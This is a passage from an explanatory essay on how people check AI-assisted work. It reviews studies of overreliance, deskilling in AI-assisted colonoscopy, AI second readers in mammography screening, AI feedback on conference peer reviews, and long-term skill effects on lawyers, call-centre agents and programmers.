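- The plan for rewriting the minutes of a council meeting left out an essential step.
- The plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps.

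The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay had no planted errors. Each error planted in the other plans carried over into the draft. Participants could not do the tasks themselves, so they could only evaluate.

Before giving their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". If the plan were for writing the bus memo, the analyst might notice, when looking for an assumption, that a step comparing her city with another assumes both have similar passengers.

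People who answered the assumption question accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance between groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption question reduced overreliance most effectively, but its advantage over clicking "Proceed", the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to add such a question, could have been due to chance.

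In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption group had the lowest rate of accurate feedback, at 33 percent, compared with 52 percent for the group without a question. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers may have coded accuracy in reverse. The same analysis shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show them doing worse. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted figures favour the assumption question; otherwise, they indicate that it made feedback less accurate.

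The questions took little extra effort. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, though people rated the assumption question alone as less mentally demanding than answering both questions. They found the combination more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly improve their ability to catch errors. Workers' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which safeguard employers should adopt.

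Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how the assumption question can help. One person who had skimmed a draft did not know where to start checking it. Prompted by the question, they went back to a step in the plan and saw that the AI had assumed it had information nobody had given it. Another person found that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

The experiment may have made people more careful than they would be at work, because it asked for feedback on every draft and offered a bonus for good feedback. People chose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written, although they could also enter their own. Like tests that an AI writes for its own code, the assumptions GPT-4o wrote may miss whatever the plan missed.

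### When there is a reliable test

Checking is much easier when a test can do most of it. In one example from *Atria Dawn*, an AI agent found a security flaw in a website, repaired it and tested the affected parts again. A person supervising this work can run the same test, which takes little effort and does not require staying alert through a long document. For code with good tests, delegating everything except evaluation can therefore be reasonable, even if the AI rarely fails.

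The test has to be independent of the work it checks. The models in Ma's study came with accuracy scores, but the agent that built them had also made up the answers they were scored on. A person who understands the problem still has to decide what a correct result would be. People may be less able to do this if they learned the work with AI, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost the most in debugging.

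Other work can be checked only by using judgment. No test can establish whether the evidence on free buses justifies running buses more often instead. To evaluate that recommendation, the analyst has to know the evidence, the city's other options and what its passengers need, so she has to do some of the research and ideation she thought she had delegated. This also takes time, so even if AI makes drafting easy, she may be able to examine fewer versions than Fourie calculated.

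A second AI that reviews the memo may share the first one's blind spots, as *Atria Dawn* warns, so agreement between two systems is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their conclusions separately.

The analyst can make part of her memo testable. If the city's accounts show that fares brought in 14 million last year, she can require the AI's program to reproduce that figure from last year's passenger numbers before she uses it to forecast. The program that left out free transfers would return 18 million and fail the test. She could then use the time she saves to work on the recommendation, starting with the evaluations that count against it.

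## Colonoscopy with AI, and then without it

Short experiments on checking AI's work can't show whether people who check with AI's help for months get worse at checking alone. Colonoscopy clinics can provide evidence on this, because they record what doctors find in each patient and whether the AI was on.

### What the AI does

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible tube with a camera to look for growths, called polyps, in the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

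AI detection systems analyse the live video and mark spots that may be polyps. The doctor still steers the camera, judges each marked spot and removes polyps when necessary. The AI takes over part of the first step in evaluating the bowel, which is noticing that something deserves a closer look. It can't mark what the camera doesn't show, so a doctor who skips a fold of the bowel wall gets no warning about polyps there.

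### The fall in four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

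The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction, to allow doctors time to get used to it.

| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
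| Patients with an adenoma found, per 1,000 | 284 | 224 | 253 |

After AI was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand than before (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 105). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). If a patient had a 28.4 percent chance of having an adenoma found before AI arrived, that chance would be about 21.5 percent afterwards, with a plausible range of 17 to 26 percent.

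The missing adenomas may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss that matters to patients.

### Did the AI cause it?

The study had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The result held after adjusting for both differences. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in 37 percent of cases, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

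Workload may have changed too. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their figures cover only diagnostic procedures, so some of the increase probably replaced screening, and the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures did. The researchers had no data on how long each bowel inspection took, which would have helped to show whether doctors were rushing.

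Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues use the short period to support their case, since experienced doctors' skills would not normally change much in that time. Both points can be right. A doctor who has become less watchful on days without AI may still be able to search as well as ever, but her patients are worse off even if she has lost no skill.

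The results with AI on make the fall harder to explain. An earlier trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If the doctors and patients had been the same as before, the rate with AI should have been about

28.4% × 1.2 ≈ 34%

but it was 25.3 percent. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Doctors who had become less careful could produce this pattern, but so could patients with fewer adenomas.

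The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it had been highest, by 8.4 points at the next highest and, judging from their figures, by about one and four points at the other two. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues note that unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average. That could explain why the rate fell more at some centres than others, but not why it fell overall, unless it was unusually high in the earlier period by chance.

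Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their finding casts doubt on earlier trials in which AI appeared to improve detection. If doctors used to AI do worse without it, the unaided groups' results in those trials may have been artificially low. But this can't account for all of AI's benefit. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied American veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly chosen to receive AI. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. Doctors at the other hospitals had not been given the devices, so reliance on them probably doesn't explain the difference.

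### Searching less and feeling less responsible

Budzyń and colleagues assume that people naturally come to rely too much on AI and so become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, but their study measured none of these things.

Some evidence suggests that doctors search less when AI is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which eye tracking showed that doctors' gaze travelled a shorter distance with AI on. The doctors also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But the fall in Poland happened with AI off, so reduced searching could explain it only if it had become a habit.

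The evidence on responsibility is less direct. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, so they had no reason to expect support. Again, the attitude would have to carry over from one day to the next. Similarly, if AI highlighted doubtful figures in every report the analyst read, then on a day without it she might assume that a page with no highlights had no errors.

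van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may practise spotting less and put more attention into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. This isn't necessarily harmful, provided that doctors keep enough skill for the times when the AI is absent or wrong. The letter says the Polish study shows such reallocation already happening, but the study found only the lower detection rate and did not measure improvement in anything else.

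### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The measure this time was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

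| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. The odds ratio for that group was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

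The two results may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The difference could also have other causes. Experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, and the Polish doctors may have missed mostly small ones.

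A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline over three years. Doctors who began with high rates seemed to improve.

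Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Ordinary learning could therefore have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different concern about the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor sees them. They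 think the patients in the two groups probably differed. They also say that the methods used in studies of deskilling vary too much to allow a firm conclusion.

Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point in their published reply to letters, describing their study as hypothesis-generating and calling for trials to establish whether the effect is real. One design they propose is a randomized crossover trial, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have affected that result too.

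### Experienced doctors and their worries

The Polish study has attracted attention partly because its doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Bastani's students were learning something new. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors lost some of a skill they already had, or at least stopped using it fully, as the airline pilots seem to have done with navigation.

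In colonoscopy, learners may even benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors.

Many clinicians worry about losing skills to AI. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, reports in *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* that 74 percent of clinicians named deskilling as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of doctors used AI for work at least once a week, up from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Healthcare Dive. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 70 percent were concerned about skill loss among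 medical students and residents, according to mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%*. These surveys don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

Some clinicians are less concerned. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved over the next 15 or 20 years until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

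The same could happen with colonoscopy if AI became good and reliable enough that doctors rarely needed to search alone. That had not happened in the Polish clinics, where detection with AI was no higher than before AI arrived. Doctors also need a way to work when the system fails, for example during a cyberattack.

To preserve that ability, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The records would be useful whatever the cause of the Polish result, because a clinic that looks only at its overall detection rate could miss a fall on days without AI. Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors already worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted after it arrived, and detection fell furthest in those 648.

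## AI as a second reader of mammograms and peer reviews

The best evidence that people can safely delegate part of evaluation comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists examine every mammogram, because one may notice a cancer the other misses. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, Swedish researchers tested whether AI could do much of the second radiologist's work.

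### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The trial ran at four screening sites in 2021 and 2022. Software randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to be read either by two radiologists without AI or with AI support. In the AI group, the Transpara system first gave the image a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading.

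Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists were told to recall women in the highest-scoring 1 percent or so unless the AI was obviously wrong. They recalled only 38.9 percent of these women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
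|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is

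338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The trial met this aim, and the rate fell by 12 percent, though that fall was not statistically significant. The difference in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031). Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings without giving more women false alarms.

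With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, although some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and that the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the least likely to become dangerous, did not rise.

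### What the radiologists gave up

The AI took over some of the noticing and also determined how much human attention each image received. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they showed radiologists the scores to make use of the bias this would cause. Seeing the scores should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

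This arrangement depends on the scores being right. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found six cancers in about 30,000 images with scores of 1 to 7, or one in 5,000. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, and a low score gives the radiologist another reason to relax. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist will see the image.

The trial did not test radiologists without AI afterwards, so it can't show whether they kept their skill. It offers a clue, though, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had made them much less careful without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, they should have found fewer cancers in the group without AI. They found 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening programme's rate when the researchers planned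 the trial. A small decline could have gone unnoticed, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much over time.

### When the AI suggests the wrong answer

The Swedish results are averages, which can improve even if AI misleads radiologists in some cases. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, looked at those cases directly. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

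| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so those cases didn't show who could work without it. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of those ratings right.

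These figures do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone, so the AI may not have caused some of the errors. A wrong rating may be off by only one category, so it is not necessarily a missed cancer. The simulated AI was wrong on about a quarter of the images, an error rate that a clinic would probably not tolerate for long.

Experience protected people better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63 percent of the time without AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63 percent of the time in both cases. With so few readers, the study can't establish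 that experts are immune, and it doesn't show how readers respond to cancers or aneurysms that an AI fails to mark.

The Swedish radiologists had two advantages over those in Dratsch's study. They looked at each image before turning on the AI's marks, and the AI gave them a risk level instead of a diagnosis. They evidently did not follow it automatically, since they did not recall most of the women it ranked as highest risk.

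### Why independent errors matter

A second reader is useful only for catching what the first one misses. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 10 percent of cancers, their errors are independent, and a woman is recalled if either finds something. Together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 percent. Now suppose the radiologist simply accepts the AI's verdict half the time and reads independently the other half. They then miss

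0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

or 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 cancers, they miss 55 instead of 10, although neither the AI nor the radiologist's eyesight has got any worse. A clinic that tested each of them separately would not discover the problem.

Two readers' errors are never fully independent, because a tumour that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others may have been impossible for anyone to find. An AI that shares few of the radiologist's blind spots may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that shares most of them.

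A second reader also adds false alarms. If two independent readers each wrongly flag 3 percent of healthy women, together they flag 5.9 percent. Screening programmes limit this by sending doubtful cases to two radiologists, who decide jointly.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists could not see the AI's results while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by about 4 percent, compared with 29 percent in the larger trial. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling such trials because they addressed different questions. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their larger gain came partly from different software and partly from letting radiologists see the AI's information as they read. If so, some loss of independence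 can be worth accepting when the AI is good, although it does harm in the cases where the AI is wrong.

### Groups that follow the same adviser

The loss is easier to see when several people judge the same thing. Suppose three analysts separately decide whether the cost estimate for free buses is sound, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

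3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

or about 90 percent of the time. Suppose they all adopt the verdict of an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. Each analyst now does better than before, but the majority does worse, because it is right only when the AI is.

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect with a mathematical model, experiments and simulations. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged, and they contributed less of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

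Fügener and colleagues propose giving different people different advice, which worked well in their simulations for both individuals and groups. The groups were simulated, so their members could not argue with one another as colleagues might. Few offices could easily arrange to vary the advice, and it is simpler to ask people to write down their own verdicts before they consult the AI.

### Who answers first

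*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested that precaution with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the heart or lungs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

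| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

Radiologists in the human-first group followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right, but with so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. The AI influenced radiologists least on critical findings, those that require immediate care, perhaps because they examined these more carefully.

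Recording an answer first took no extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the human-first group hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of the ones the AI disagreed with. The AI alone was right 94 percent of the time, more often than either group, so they probably should have changed more. They seem to have anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's.

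A newer trial with human doctors also found no overall advantage in having them answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The AI compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

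The human-first doctors, who had scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's advice, did use it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The discussion of differences may explain why they revised more readily than the veterinary radiologists, who saw only the AI's verdicts and confidence levels. However, the AI alone scored 87 percent, so following its advice was usually a good idea. Because the researchers did not plant errors in the advice, the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

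Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. In 58 cases, they checked how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3 percent of cases when the AI had answered first, and in 48 percent when it had already received the doctor's answer. A doctor may take such agreement for confirmation when the AI has partly repeated what she told it.

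The analyst faces the same problem if she pastes in her cost estimate for free buses and asks the AI whether it looks right. She could give the AI the raw figures in a new conversation, without her estimate, and compare its result with hers. If the two differ widely, she would know to recheck both.

People who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's may still not reconsider it carefully. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then again with AI. They sometimes changed a rating after the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, so the AI may have reassured them without prompting a second look.

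Human-first evaluation, like human-first ideation, leaves a record of what a person thought without help, an advantage that neither trial measured. An analyst who wants to keep her judgment can save her first verdicts and compare them over a year.

### AI comments on peer reviews

Scientific conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before accepting it, but the number of papers has grown faster than the supply of careful reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, received 61 percent more submissions in 2025 than the year before. Authors complain of reviews that call a paper "not novel" without explaining why.

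*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial there in which AI commented on the reviews but did not judge the papers. The researchers randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for possible feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system did not see the reviewer's scores and was told not to suggest new criticisms. The reviewer could ignore the comments, and the paper's authors never saw them.

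In all, 18,946 reviews received comments, at about 50 cents per review. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of these, compared with 9.4 percent of the reviews in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, or about one in six. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average effect of offering feedback was much smaller. Reviews in the group selected for feedback grew by 14 words more than those in the control group.

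In the discussion that followed, authors wrote replies that were 6 percent longer when their reviewer had been in the feedback group, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5 percent longer. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

That is roughly what one would hope for from a system meant to improve reviewers' explanations without changing their judgments. But the trial did not measure whether the judgments were good. Thakkar and colleagues planted no errors in the papers, so we don't know whether the feedback helped reviewers find real flaws. The AI also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to support any such comment with a quotation from the paper.

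Two revisions show how differently reviewers can use the same kind of help. One reviewer objected to an assumption behind a paper's theorems. When the AI asked why the assumption was a problem, the reviewer wrote a detailed paragraph about two earlier papers that had gone beyond it. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one visual task. The AI offered two example questions about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. Both reviews became more specific, but only the first revision shows more of the reviewer's own thinking.

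### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers delegate much more. According to Naddaf in *Nature*, Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully generated about 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and that more than half showed signs of AI use. Detection software makes mistakes, and some reviewers may have reached their own verdict and had AI write it up, so these figures don't measure how many reviewers delegated the judgment itself.

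AI-written comments can still help authors. Thakkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 57 percent of 308 researchers found GPT-4's feedback on their papers helpful. An author who asks for such feedback knows it came from an AI and can ignore it, but a conference that receives a fully generated review may believe an expert has read the paper. In the 2025 trial, reviewers had to submit their reviews before the AI commented on them, although nothing prevented them from using another AI system to write those reviews.

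Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because reviewers disagree. In a 2014 experiment at another machine-learning conference, two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers. Combining several opinions reduces the effect of any one reviewer's mistakes, but only if the opinions are separate. If each paper gets four reviews and AI writes 21 percent of all reviews at random, the chance that a paper gets at least two AI-written reviews is

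1 − 0.79⁴ − 4 × 0.21 × 0.79³ ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. If both come from the same model and recommend rejection, the conference may count them as two opinions when they are closer to one.

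## Months and years of AI use

Most experiments on delegation last about an hour, too short to show whether people gradually lose skills or come to delegate more. A few studies have followed workers and learners for months or years.

### Patent lawyers after three months

A patent application describes an invention and makes claims, which define what the patent would protect. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They randomly gave some a specialised AI tool for drafting and critiquing claims, and training in its use. These lawyers also used the tool in their daily work, while the control group did the study's tasks without AI.

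*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the registered plan for the trial, called for two rounds of tasks three months apart. Lawyers received an inventor's notes, figures and a primary claim. They had to write five to eight further claims and a detailed description, then mark up two sample drafts written by someone else. Raters scored the work for qualities such as legal strength, technical accuracy and completeness, without knowing which lawyers had access to AI.

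Ten days into the trial, lawyers with AI wrote drafts that scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and at 90 days the gap was 0.38, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones.

After 90 days, the patent lawyers in the experiment reviewed drafts without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Junior lawyers who had been using AI showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that this group had more strong scores and more weak ones than the junior control group. Autor and colleagues take this to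 mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

Reviewing a draft is evaluation, so the seniors' result is evidence against the idea that experts who delegate drafting soon lose the ability to judge it. They may even have had more practice at judging, since someone had to check what the AI wrote. A senior lawyer exercises her judgment when she spots a weak claim in an AI draft, but a junior may accept the claim because he can't see the weakness. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn anything lasting from AI-assisted work. The final test covered only reviewing, so it cannot show whether the lawyers still drafted as well by themselves.

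The result for juniors is much less certain. Only seven juniors in the control group took the final test. The average of seven scores has a standard error of about

1 / √7 ≈ 0.38

standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors'. With so few people to compare against, it is also hard to tell how much wider the juniors' scores had spread. In addition, 42 of the 133 lawyers did not complete the study. Google funded the work, and the participating firms draft patents for Google.

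Still, a firm that looked only at assisted drafts would have concluded that AI helped its juniors most. Autor has warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

### Call-centre workers during outages

Some evidence suggests that beginners can learn from AI at work. In the study of customer service agents that Crowston and Bolici cite as an example of levelling, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that agents who had used the AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting the assistant.

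*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that less experienced agents seemed to pick up ways of communicating that stronger agents used. Tsipursky's explanation is that an agent gets useful feedback by revising a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a solution may skip the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

An outage has some advantages over a planned test, because the agents did their ordinary work and couldn't prepare for the outage. But the study covered one kind of work at one firm, and agents get faster with ordinary experience anyway. Speed is also a narrow measure, since an agent may have learned a few good phrases for calming an angry customer without getting better at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

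Other long-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study in which AI route suggestions made low-skilled taxi drivers more productive without improving their skills. In hospital emergency departments, adopting a tool that recommended decisions was associated with slower learning from experience. Chess computers, by contrast, raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves.

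### Competitive programmers over eight years

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise programming and enter unsupervised contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces has banned AI from its rated contests since September 2024 but does not enforce the ban. Of these users, 2,480 had also reached the finals of one of two supervised contests that exclude AI: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for individual school students.

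Yao could not see who used AI. Instead, he looked for three habits that AI-assisted practice might produce:

- solving more problems on the first attempt
- making fewer attempts per solved problem
- retrying less often within 30 minutes of a failed attempt.

He combined these habits into a score he calls an AI-prompt signature and compared it with how much each user's Codeforces rating had risen since ChatGPT's release. The table shows the difference in rating gain associated with a one-unit stronger signature among users who started with similar ratings.

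| When the user entered rated contests | Had not reached the AI-free finals | Had reached them |
|---|---|---|
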